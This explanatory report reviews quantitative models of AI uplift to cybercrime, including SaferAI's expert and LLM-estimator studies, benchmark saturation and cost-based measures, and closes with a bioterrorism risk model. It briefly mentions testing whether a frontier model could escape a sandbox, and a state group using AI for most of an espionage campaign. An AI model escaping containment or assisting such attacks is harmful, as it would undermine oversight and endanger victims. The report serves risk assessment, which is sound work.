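SaferAI's ransomware study gave the experts far more time than the pilot, but both used the IDEA protocol, a structured procedure for expert elicitation. The name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. The protocol is a version of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s to collect expert judgements over several rounds. In the ransomware study it worked as follows:

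1. **Investigate.** Each expert studied the scenario, the baseline and the benchmark tasks, and answered alone. An answer consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them, and written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The experts compared answers in an online workshop. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, led the discussion and probed the reasoning. The aim was to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts did not have to agree.
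3. **Estimate.** Each expert worked alone again and gave a second, final set of answers.
4. **Aggregate.** The team combined the final answers mathematically.

Experts asked for a range at a fixed confidence level, such as 90%, tend to make it too narrow. To reduce this overconfidence, the protocol has them choose the range first and then state how confident they are in it.

To combine the answers, the team first turns each one into a probability distribution. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities, such as the number of gangs, it uses a PERT distribution, which has a lowest possible value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest possible value *b*. Its mean is:

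mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If the lowest possible number of attempts is 100, the most likely is 200 and the highest is 900, the mean is 300.

The simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every risk factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the total. It repeats this many times, with each expert equally likely to be picked. Suppose one expert believes that AI doubles each of three factors and another believes it has no effect. The first expert's total is eight times the baseline and the second's equals the baseline, so the average is 4.5 times the baseline. If the simulation instead picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be 1.5³, or about 3.4 times the baseline, and many draws would combine the two experts' values in a way that neither believes.

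### The ransomware study

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The ransomware model had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert faced 50 questions per round, which required 200 numbers plus written reasons. To limit the work, the team skipped steps with a baseline success rate of 85% or more, where AI could add little. Even so, this one scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

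The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, and this disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Their disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly constant, partly because a step that already succeeds 60% of the time can't go above 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit.

Estimates rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks than across the Cybench tasks. The experts may have found real software flaws more informative than competition puzzles, or the five BountyBench tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty. Murray and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

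Some of the experts' estimates also showed signs of error. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure that was a third of it, and another gave the same figure for all five levels of ability.

The team tested whether the experts were less sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group. It could not measure their accuracy because nobody knows the true values. For each answer, it compared the width of the expert's range with the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's average, using a Spearman correlation, which compares two sets of numbers by rank. The correlation is 1 if an expert's ranges always get wider as their best guesses get further from the group's average, and close to 0 if there is no relation.

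The nine experts' results ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some widened their ranges when they differed from their colleagues and others barely did. A low result can reflect good judgement, because an expert who knows something the others don't should be confident even when far from the group. The whole group may also be wrong, so a high result doesn't guarantee good judgement.

### Language models as estimators

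Human estimates took eight weeks and cost $10,000 per scenario, so estimates for all nine scenarios would have cost about $90,000. SaferAI used human experts only for ransomware against small firms, and LLM estimators for the other eight.

The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas with different backgrounds in cybersecurity. One persona in the general method, for example, leads a team that stages attacks to test companies' defences. Following the prompt, the model first works out what skills a benchmark task requires and how an AI with those skills could help an attacker. It then makes an initial estimate, checks its confidence and the practical implications, and gives a final answer. The team used a single round because a second had made little difference in early trials. One human expert reviewed all the resulting figures for implausible values.

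To test the method, the team also ran the LLM estimators on the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

Because the factors multiply, differences in the quantities can dominate the total. If the LLM estimators put the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack each 55% below the human figures, their product would be about 9% of the human one (0.45³), an elevenfold gap. Estimates that were 6% too low on each of five steps would reduce the total by only about a quarter. In SaferAI's comparison, the human estimate of total uplift was in places more than ten times the LLM estimate. A few very high estimates also pulled up the human mean, which lay above the middle half of the distribution.

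The LLM estimators' five personas also agreed with one another more than the nine human experts did, which could mean real agreement or that the personas were too alike. The human experts became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, but the LLM estimators showed no such pattern. Like some participants in the pilot, the LLM estimators sometimes predicted less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one.

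Narrow ranges can distort the results even when the best guess is reasonable. The ransomware baseline has a best guess of ten gangs and a range of 1 to 40. If we treat 1 and 40 as the limits of a PERT distribution, the mean is 13.5. If an LLM estimator keeps the best guess of ten but narrows the limits to 8 and 12, the mean falls to 10, and AI appears to have reduced the number of gangs by about a quarter. Murray and colleagues found that this effect, along with predictions that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, lowered some of their results in other scenarios.

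### A larger test of the estimators

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested LLM estimators more thoroughly, though not fully independently, since Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cybercrime report. The main panels used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both well behind today's models. Each panel had five personas. For the comparisons with human experts, another copy of the model summarised the arguments between rounds.

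In one experiment, Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's score on a benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. The benchmarks were Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known software flaws. Predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores.

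Most of the accuracy came from knowing the agents' names, so the panels relied heavily on what they already knew about each AI model. The experiment shows that the panels can predict benchmark results, which is a different task from predicting how a benchmark result will affect crime. Their stated ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated both SaferAI studies. On the pilot's malware question, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried human group by an average of 5 percentage points. Opus 4.1's estimates differed from that group's by about 13 points and were generally higher. The two human groups were almost 17 points apart. SaferAI's own estimator had resembled the more cautious experts, so an LLM estimator's agreement with one human panel is weak evidence that it is right.

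In the ransomware study, the panels again followed the human experts on probabilities but diverged from them on counts. At high levels of ability, Opus 4.1 predicted more uplift in the number of gangs and attempts than the experts did, whereas SaferAI's estimator had tended to predict less, so LLM estimators do not always underestimate quantities.

One discrepancy came from the wording of a question. In the ransomware baseline, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. When asked about the amount paid, four of the five personas in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and asked it again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median at every level of ability, while Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the median at the highest level. Repeating the question with a human panel would have required reconvening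 the experts.

The experiments also suggest that adding personas is a poor way to get varied opinions. Personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between language models was still 4.4. SaferAI's five personas all used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the spread of their answers probably understates the real uncertainty.

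### Do the benchmarks resemble real attacks?

Human and LLM estimators both face the difficulty of inferring how criminals behave from puzzles and software flaws. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), who both later took part in SaferAI's pilot, argue that a benchmark covers only a small part of what determines risk. They think analysts also need to ask whether attackers would adopt the AI, which depends on whether it saves money, allows more attacks, is easy to use and helps to evade defences. The damage then depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

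Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, and ChatGPT became available in November 2022. Yet the FBI did not record a notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group saw phishing attacks rise until March 2023 and then fall suddenly, and it attributed the fall to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the number of attacks.

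They add that the studies may have tested the wrong skill. According to the researcher Cormac Herley, scammers deliberately write suspicious emails so that only the most gullible people reply. A more convincing email could be worse for that purpose.

The phishing data are from the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals might have been slow to adopt it. By late 2025, Murray and colleagues could cite cases where AI had meaningfully helped attackers. The phishing figures are therefore poor evidence about attackers today, but whether an AI can help attackers is still a different question from whether they use it.

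SaferAI's models partly address the objection, because they have separate factors for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. But the team also ties these factors to Cybench or BountyBench. An expert who learns that an AI can solve the hardest BountyBench task must estimate how many more gangs will take up ransomware, which depends on profits, policing and the supply of recruits. The benchmark measures none of these. This may be another reason the experts disagreed so much about quantities.

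Some experts told SaferAI that the task they were given had little to do with the step they were estimating. In the discussion below *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI says that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its approach. It plans to add more realistic simulations, records of what AI models do during tests, and incident data.

### What happens when AI solves every task?

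Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges it was given, in each of ten attempts. Anthropic said the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the most capable models.

BountyBench's detection tasks also leave little room to measure further improvement. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that combines GPT-5.5 with automated code analysis and detected 44 of 46 BountyBench flaws (96%). The highest rate reported before that was 20%. *Antiproof* counted a flaw as detected if the system's report described essentially the same problem. This differs from the original scoring, so the 96% is not strictly comparable with SaferAI's 12.5%.

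In SaferAI's models, an AI that could solve everything in both Cybench and BountyBench was a hypothetical future case. Today's AI can solve everything in Cybench and almost everything in the detection part of BountyBench. On the pilot's scale, it raises the chance of the malware step from 25% to between 40% and 65%.

An even better AI would receive the same estimate, because the scale has no higher level. Analysts could extend the curve beyond the last task, but the experts never judged that part of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a case where a similar limit hid a real difference between models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview appeared similar because their scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, but the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing working attacks.

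An AI with a perfect score can also have weaknesses. Outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The same version failed a simulation involving industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). An expert who imagines an AI that solves every Cybench challenge may assume it has no such weaknesses.

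More realistic tests are useful only until AI models master them. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos has completed every simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Finer grading would help for a while. *ExploitBench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for recording only success or failure, since triggering a flaw is much easier than using it to take control of a computer.

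### Measuring cost instead

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different measure, which is how much AI reduces the cost of an attack. Murray and colleagues describe the method in three stages. Rodriguez and colleagues first chose representative types of attack, drawing on more than 12,000 real cases involving AI. They then asked experts which steps were bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of the attack's total resources. Finally, they measured how much AI reduced the cost of those steps.

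Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work (all numbers are invented): 5 to choose a target, 50 to find a usable flaw, 30 to write malware and 15 to move through the network. Every step except choosing a target is a bottleneck. An AI that chose targets instantly would save only 5 days. If AI instead cuts the search for a flaw from 50 days to 10, the attack takes 60 days, and the same gang can make two-thirds more attempts a year.

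Cost is easier to estimate than the chance of success, because researchers can time people doing a task with and without AI instead of guessing how solving a puzzle translates into a criminal's chance of success. Cost can also keep falling after a success rate reaches 100%, although there is little left to save on a step that is already almost free.

Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities to costs because probabilities apply to more kinds of risk and are easier to combine. An attack's cost may include money, time and specialist knowledge, which analysts have to convert into a common unit. SaferAI considers cost elsewhere, such as when estimating how many attacks a gang attempts. The team accepts that the two approaches complement each other and that cost may be a simpler way to think about uplift.

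The two methods can identify different bottlenecks. In the ransomware baseline, running malicious code fails half the time, which makes it a bottleneck for SaferAI even if it takes little effort. A slow but reliable step would be a bottleneck only under the cost method. The results of the 10% rule also depend on how analysts divide the attack into steps. A step that takes 18% of the resources is a bottleneck, but if analysts split it into two equal parts, neither part is.

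Harm also depends on what attackers do with the time they save. A gang that saves 40 days of work might launch more attacks, choose better-defended targets or work less. To estimate yearly losses, analysts would still have to judge how many extra attacks would follow and how many would succeed.

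## What did the cybercrime models find?

In seven of SaferAI's nine scenarios, estimated yearly harm is higher when attackers use the best AI of October 2025 than when they have no useful AI help, and higher still when they use an AI that solves every benchmark task. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Except for ransomware against small firms, the results depend entirely on LLM estimators.

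### Two levels of AI

To place the October 2025 AI on the experts' scale, the team had to convert each benchmark score into a single hardest task. On BountyBench, the leading AI agent had detected five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would take the sum past 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. Twelve of those 14 were tasks the agent hadn't solved, and the method leaves out the three harder ones it had.

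The best AI is now closer to the second level, an AI that solves everything, than to the first. At both levels, the models assume that every attacker has full access to the AI, with no safeguards.

### Results by scenario

The table compares the October 2025 level with the baseline.

| Scenario | Yearly harm | Chance of success | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud (OC1) | Higher | Higher | Largest rise of the nine |
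| Data theft with bought passwords (OC2) | Higher | Not higher | Large rise in the number of attacks |
| Theft of login details for resale (OC2) | Higher | Higher | At least one factor fell |
| Flooding a service with traffic (OC3) | Higher | Higher | At least one factor fell |
| Ransomware, small firms (OC3) | Higher | Higher | Humans and LLMs both made estimates |
| Ransomware, large firms (OC3) | Lower | Higher | Lower estimated ransoms |
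| Sabotage, small infrastructure (OC4) | Higher | Higher | Successful attacks rise more than at large sites |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure (OC4) | Higher | Higher | Number of attackers rises relative to small sites |
| State espionage (OC5) | Lower | Not higher | All four factors fell |

Murray and colleagues found no clear relation between the attackers' skill and the size of the uplift. The October 2025 AI gave the largest uplift in the amateur phishing scenario, in which a lone criminal breaks into a company's email and changes the bank details on a genuine invoice. The LLM estimators' rationale was that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about targets. But neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the evidence for this estimate is among the weakest in the study.

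For sabotage of large infrastructure, the LLM estimators predicted a jump between the two levels. By their estimates, the AI of the time couldn't help much with sophisticated attacks, but AI that solved all the benchmark tasks probably could.

### Ransomware against small firms

The paper presents most of its multiples as bar charts, but for ransomware against small firms it also lists the LLM estimators' values for each risk factor. The next table compares their most likely values with the baseline. Stages without new estimates keep their baseline success rates, and the last row is the product of the other four rows.

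| | No useful AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Yearly harm | $102 million | about $245 million | about $555 million |

By this calculation, harm is about 2.4 times the baseline at the first level and 5.4 times at the second. The paper's charts compare means instead of most likely values, so their multiples can differ from these.

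The full simulation gives a 90% interval of $9 million to $1.7 billion a year at the first level and $30 million to $2.9 billion at the second. The most likely totals are $103 million at the first level and $196 million at the second. The closeness of the $103 million total to the $102 million baseline doesn't mean AI made no difference, because the two figures were calculated differently. The baseline is a product of most likely values. A simulation with lopsided ranges peaks below that product, since in most draws at least one factor falls well below its most likely value.

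Although they judged a weaker AI on Cybench, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the LLM estimators. The LLM estimators worked through ten tasks per benchmark and the humans only five, so the team had to match the October 2025 AI to different tasks. For the AI's hardest Cybench challenge, the LLM estimates used one that had taken the fastest human team 43 minutes, while the nearest one available in the human estimates had taken 11 minutes.

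The human experts disagreed about what keeps people out of ransomware. Some said the main barrier isn't technical, since LockBit had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old, publicly available ransomware code and work alone, although victims may not take threats from an unknown gang seriously. They also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

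### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues separate three ways in which AI could help attackers. Efficacy uplift measures how much more often attacks succeed:

efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ baseline chance of success

Volume uplift measures how many more attacks there are:

volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor, with AI) ÷ (actors × attempts per actor, at baseline)

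With the most likely values for small-firm ransomware, the October 2025 AI multiplies the success rate of attempts by 1.6 (efficacy uplift) and their number by 1.3 (volume uplift). For the stronger AI, these figures are 2.1 and 2.2. The October 2025 AI therefore mainly makes each attempt more likely to succeed, while the stronger AI raises the success rate and the number of attempts about equally. The change in total harm is the product of the two uplifts and the factor by which damage per success rises.

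Across the nine scenarios, volume uplift is largest for phishing and for data theft with bought passwords. Attacks in the data-theft scenario are no more likely to succeed with the October 2025 AI, but total harm rises because there are more of them, which shows why it helps to separate the two measures.

Target uplift means that attackers can move on to larger, richer or better-defended victims. The team has no formula for it, so they compare the paired scenarios. For ransomware, AI increases the number of gangs attacking small firms but barely changes the number attacking large ones, so there is no clear sign of target uplift. The sabotage results are mixed. The small target is a regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers, and the large one has 7 to 9 million. As AI improves, the number of attackers targeting the large company rises relative to the number targeting the small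 one, but successful attacks on it increase less.

A ratio also can't describe attacks that nobody attempts today. If no amateur hackers target a uranium-processing plant, the baseline is zero and the ratio is undefined. Analysts would have to estimate the new number of attacks directly.

### Dividing the uplift among the factors

When several factors change together, the dollar contribution of each depends on the order in which the changes are counted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that yearly harm starts at $10 million and AI doubles the number of gangs and makes success 1.5 times as likely. Doubling the gangs adds $10 million if it is counted first, but $15 million if it is counted second, because the higher success rate has already raised harm to $15 million.

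Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, remove this dependence by averaging over every possible order. Murray and colleagues apply them to the logarithm of total harm:

Shapley value of a factor = average, over all orders, of log(total after the factor changes) − log(total before)

In a multiplicative model, if AI multiplies a factor by *g*, it also multiplies the total by *g*, whichever factors have already changed. The logarithm of the total therefore rises by log *g* in every order, so the average is log *g* and there is no need to work through the orders.

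The team then divides each value by the sum of all the absolute values. The next table extends the invented example to four factors, using natural logarithms.

| Factor | Invented gain | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | × 2 | 0.69 | 52% |
| Attempts per gang | × 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Chance of success | × 1.5 | 0.41 | 31% |
| Damage per success | × 0.8 | −0.22 | −17% |

The total rises to 2.4 times its original value (2 × 1 × 1.5 × 0.8). A negative share means the factor reduced harm. The size of the overall change can't be determined from the shares, because a scenario in which harm rose by 1% and one in which it rose tenfold could have identical shares.

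In SaferAI's results, no single factor accounts for most of the change across all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor is never the largest contributor. The LLM estimators' rationale was that more attacks would increase the risk of attracting the police and require more infrastructure. In the small-firm scenario, at the most likely values, the chance of success accounts for 57% of the uplift at the first level and 44% at the second. The number of gangs accounts for 21% and 34%, respectively.

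The team also applied the method to the stages of an attack and found that five tactics had the most influence across the scenarios: Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Impact. This is partly due to the questions the team asked. In the small-firm model, only these five stages were below the 85% cut-off for new estimates, so no other stage could have shown an uplift.

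### Where attacks fail

A stage where AI helps a lot may still be one where many attacks fail. For small-firm ransomware, SaferAI used the human estimates to measure how much each stage limits the attackers:

bottleneck share = log(1 ÷ stage's success rate) ÷ sum of the same quantity over all stages

A stage that always succeeds scores zero, and the score rises with the failure rate. With the most likely baseline values, Execution scores 25% and Initial Access 19%.

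Initial Access remains the second-largest bottleneck with the October 2025 AI but becomes less important at the higher level, where Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement are relatively harder. The experts noted that the harder BountyBench tasks involve exploiting the kinds of flaw that let an attacker into a network. The LLM estimates shift in a similar way. The estimated success rate for Initial Access rises from 60% at baseline to 77% at the second level, while the rate for Lateral Movement rises only from 65% to 71%. The reasoning given with these estimates was that a well-divided network would stop an attacker however good the AI was. If that is right, dividing up internal networks becomes more valuable as break-ins get easier.

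SaferAI reports another, less certain shift. Without AI, Privilege Escalation is a bigger bottleneck than Lateral Movement, and with the October 2025 AI the order reverses. But in the most likely baseline values, Lateral Movement already has a lower success rate (65%) than Privilege Escalation (70%). The reported baseline order is probably due to the range for Privilege Escalation, which extends down to 25% and lowers its average, while the range for Lateral Movement goes no lower than 50%. The reversal may therefore reflect the team's uncertainty about Privilege Escalation more than any change in the attacks.

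### Can AI make spies less dangerous?

In the espionage scenario, a leading state's best hackers steal missile and aircraft designs using malware that keeps rewriting itself. With the October 2025 AI, the estimates for the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all fall. The estimated harm from ransomware against large firms also falls with this AI, even though the chance of success rises.

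Murray and colleagues attribute both falls to the LLM estimators, which expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Several small reductions, multiplied together, produce a large overall reduction.

The narrower ranges can have a large effect on their own. Suppose each of the four baseline factors has a long upper tail that puts its mean 20% above its most likely value (an invented figure). If an LLM estimator keeps all four most likely values but makes the ranges symmetrical, each mean equals the most likely value. The expected total then falls to 1 ÷ 1.2⁴, or 48% of the baseline, so estimated harm drops by about half even though the estimator predicted no change in any factor.

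The prediction that AI would hinder attackers is hard to accept for real spies. A team that finds an AI tool unhelpful can stop using it, and the LLM estimators' output also said that a top state team could probably limit the problem. Jackson and colleagues describe a November 2025 report from Anthropic about an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work. The group evidently found AI useful, though this doesn't prove that AI made the campaign more successful.

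Murray and colleagues also use the problem with the ranges to explain why individual factors fell in the scenarios for data theft, stolen login details and traffic flooding. Total harm still rose in those three, but the increases are probably too small. To avoid the problem, modellers could ask the estimators how much AI would multiply each baseline value, then apply that multiplier to the whole baseline range.

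### Berkeley's phishing network

Jackson and colleagues start from a proposed threshold instead of a specific attack. The threshold is crossed if AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or if it causes a rapid or dramatic shift in the threats they face. They divide the threshold into six areas, including reconnaissance, exploit development and social engineering, but develop only AI-aided phishing in detail.

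The Berkeley phishing network includes the type of attacker, the AI's command of language and the credibility of the message, along with the defenders' email filtering, their detection rate and how quickly they adapt. Its final outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. SaferAI's phishing model also estimates how much money is stolen, whereas the Berkeley network would need more variables to estimate financial harm.

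Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked on links in fully automated AI phishing messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. Human experts did about as well as the AI. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. Jackson and colleagues also cite an industry count of phishing attacks, which roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. That period begins more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so we can't tell from the count alone how much AI contributed.

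As a rough illustration, if a filter stops 97.25% of AI-written messages and people click on 54% of the rest, about 1.5% of all messages sent lead to a click. That is far below the 12% for ordinary phishing without the filter. The result depends on how many companies use such a filter and whether attackers learn to write messages that get past it, so a working network would need probabilities for both.

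Jackson and colleagues don't supply those probabilities or estimate the chance that AI crosses their threshold. Their tables mostly list the kinds of evidence that could inform each variable, such as capability tests, red-teaming and threat reports. They call their small networks illustrative "toy" models and acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities.

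They do suggest combining expert judgement with data as it arrives by treating an expert's estimate as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose, using invented figures, that an expert puts the chance of a click at 30%, and analysts give this the weight of 10 observations, or 3 clicks in 10 messages. If a later trial finds 20 clicks in 40 messages, the combined estimate is 23 in 50, or 46%. SaferAI's models have no comparable step for updating experts' estimates.

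### Larger attacks

SaferAI mainly modelled kinds of attack that were already common, whereas some newer work concerns rare disasters. GovAI's July 2026 report, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, models how AI could help attackers build worms that destroy data. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. SaferAI's ransomware model counts separate break-ins, each with its own chance of success, so it isn't suited to an attack in which one success leads to thousands more.

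GovAI's *Threat Modeling* also lists a July 2026 report on the American power grid. The report describes a catastrophic attack as one that leaves around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. In SaferAI's scenario for large infrastructure, about 1 million customers lose power, so SaferAI's sabotage results don't measure how likely a national blackout is.

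## What does the model of a lone attacker causing an epidemic find?

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic on purpose, so there are no past attacks to count. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) instead starts from the number of people who might be able to cause one. He estimates a 0.15% chance per year that a lone attacker causes an epidemic (90% credible interval 0.02% to 1.4%). If AI could teach laboratory skills to many more people and help them plan an attack, the chance would rise to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). The AI-assisted figures assume no new safeguards.

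"Expected deaths" is an average over possible outcomes. In almost every year nobody would die, and in a rare bad year the toll could reach millions.

Righetti defines a lone attacker as anyone acting alone, or in a group of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. The model leaves out states, larger groups, accidents and diseases that don't spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests treating its results as a lower bound on total biological risk.

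### The six factors

The model multiplies six risk factors:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

"People" means those with enough money to equip a laboratory. Laboratory success is the share who could make a known virus in good working conditions. Operational success is the share of those who could also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. The share who try includes anyone who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to cause an epidemic. The last two factors are the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic and the number of people it would then kill.

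Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups. Where a cell has two values, the second is for the AI-assisted scenario.

| Risk factor | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
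| Share who try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The AI-assisted scenario begins when AI crosses two capability thresholds. AI crosses the laboratory threshold if, in a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. It crosses the planning threshold if a panel of security specialists gives graduates' AI-assisted plans an average score of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

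Righetti keeps operational success the same even though the scenario includes AI help with planning. The few graduates who could make a virus today are probably unusually capable, so they would also be good at the rest of the attack. With AI, many more could make one, but they would be more ordinary, and Righetti assumes that the help with planning roughly makes up for this.

### Reworking the arithmetic

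One row of the report's summary table is mislabelled. The table describes operational success as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the body of the report defines the same numbers as success rates. The body also estimates that 33,000 PhDs could make a virus and that 22,000 of them would get past the other obstacles, so about two-thirds succeed. A reader who relies on the table would subtract the success rates from 100% and may get 0.17% a year for the baseline and 2.4% with AI, which is more than twice Righetti's 1.0%.

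With the correct definition, the calculation is:

| Group | Capable people, baseline | Releases per year, baseline | Capable people, with AI | Releases per year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,100 | 0.0060 | 40,200 | 0.0121 |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 0.0016 | 572,000 | 0.0343 |
| Other adults | 52,000 | 0.0005 | 520,000 | 0.0104 |
| Total | 124,100 | 0.0081 | 1,132,200 | 0.0568 |

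In the model, a fifth of releases cause an epidemic, so the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.16% at baseline and 1.1% with AI, close to the simulated values of 0.15% and 1.05%. The summary table lists an operational success rate of 33% for the two larger groups, but the detailed results list 26%. With 33%, the annual probabilities would be 0.17% and 1.4%.

The wrong reading halves the PhDs' success rate and at least doubles everyone else's. These errors nearly cancel at baseline, where PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk, so the mistake is hard to notice there. With AI, PhDs account for only about a fifth of the risk, so the overestimates for the other groups outweigh the underestimate for PhDs.

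Simple multiplication doesn't reproduce the death figures either. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750 expected deaths a year, not 2,000, and a 1.05% chance is about 26,000, not 14,000. These products are higher because 2.5 million is roughly the mean of a very skewed distribution. Righetti puts deaths per epidemic between 100,000 and 10 million, and if they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is only 1 million. His central death figures are medians of the simulated results, so the few enormous epidemics that raise the mean hardly affect them.

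The means are more relevant than the medians for weighing the cost of safeguards against the average harm they would prevent. If the simulated totals also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their means are about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 with AI. The increase would then be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of the 12,000 that Righetti reports and values at about $100 billion.

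### What produces the sevenfold rise?

In the model, AI multiplies the number of people capable of causing an epidemic by about ten but the probability of an epidemic by only seven, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try.

The laboratory trial in the threshold would measure only one of the changes, the rise in science graduates' success rate from 1% to 11%. That rise alone increases the annual probability from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that the same AI would double the PhDs' success rate and multiply other adults' by ten, which brings the probability to 0.69%. The remaining increase, to 1.1%, comes from the assumption that people without a biology PhD would be twice as likely to try if they knew that AI had improved their chances.

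A trial that found a gain of exactly 10 points would therefore support a threefold rise in risk. The other increases depend on judgements about people who weren't in the trial and about motives that no trial could measure.

Righetti also considers a scenario in which AI or another technology helps identify more dangerous viruses. The annual probability rises only a little more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year (4,000 to 985,000) because each epidemic could be much deadlier.

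### Data and judgement

Righetti rates the evidence for each factor. The ranges below are his 90% intervals, and the first four are for science graduates at baseline.

| Risk factor | Range | Evidence | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10–40 million | High | Education and wealth statistics, mostly American |
| Laboratory success | 0.1–4% | Low | Interviews and expert surveys |
| Operational success | 10–70% | Medium | Records of other terrorist plots and crimes |
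| Share who try, per million | 0.003–0.3 | Low | Rare historical cases and comparisons with other violence |
| Chance of an epidemic | 10–40% | Low | Private conversations with experts |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000–10 million | High | Natural epidemics since 1600 |

The ratings and the widths of the ranges don't always match. Natural epidemics are well documented, but they vary so much in size that the range spans a factor of 100. The range for the chance of an epidemic is much narrower, although Righetti found no published estimate. The experts he surveyed also split into two groups over whether any known virus design would spread widely enough. He withholds much of his reasoning on this factor for security, so outsiders can't check whether the narrow range is justified.

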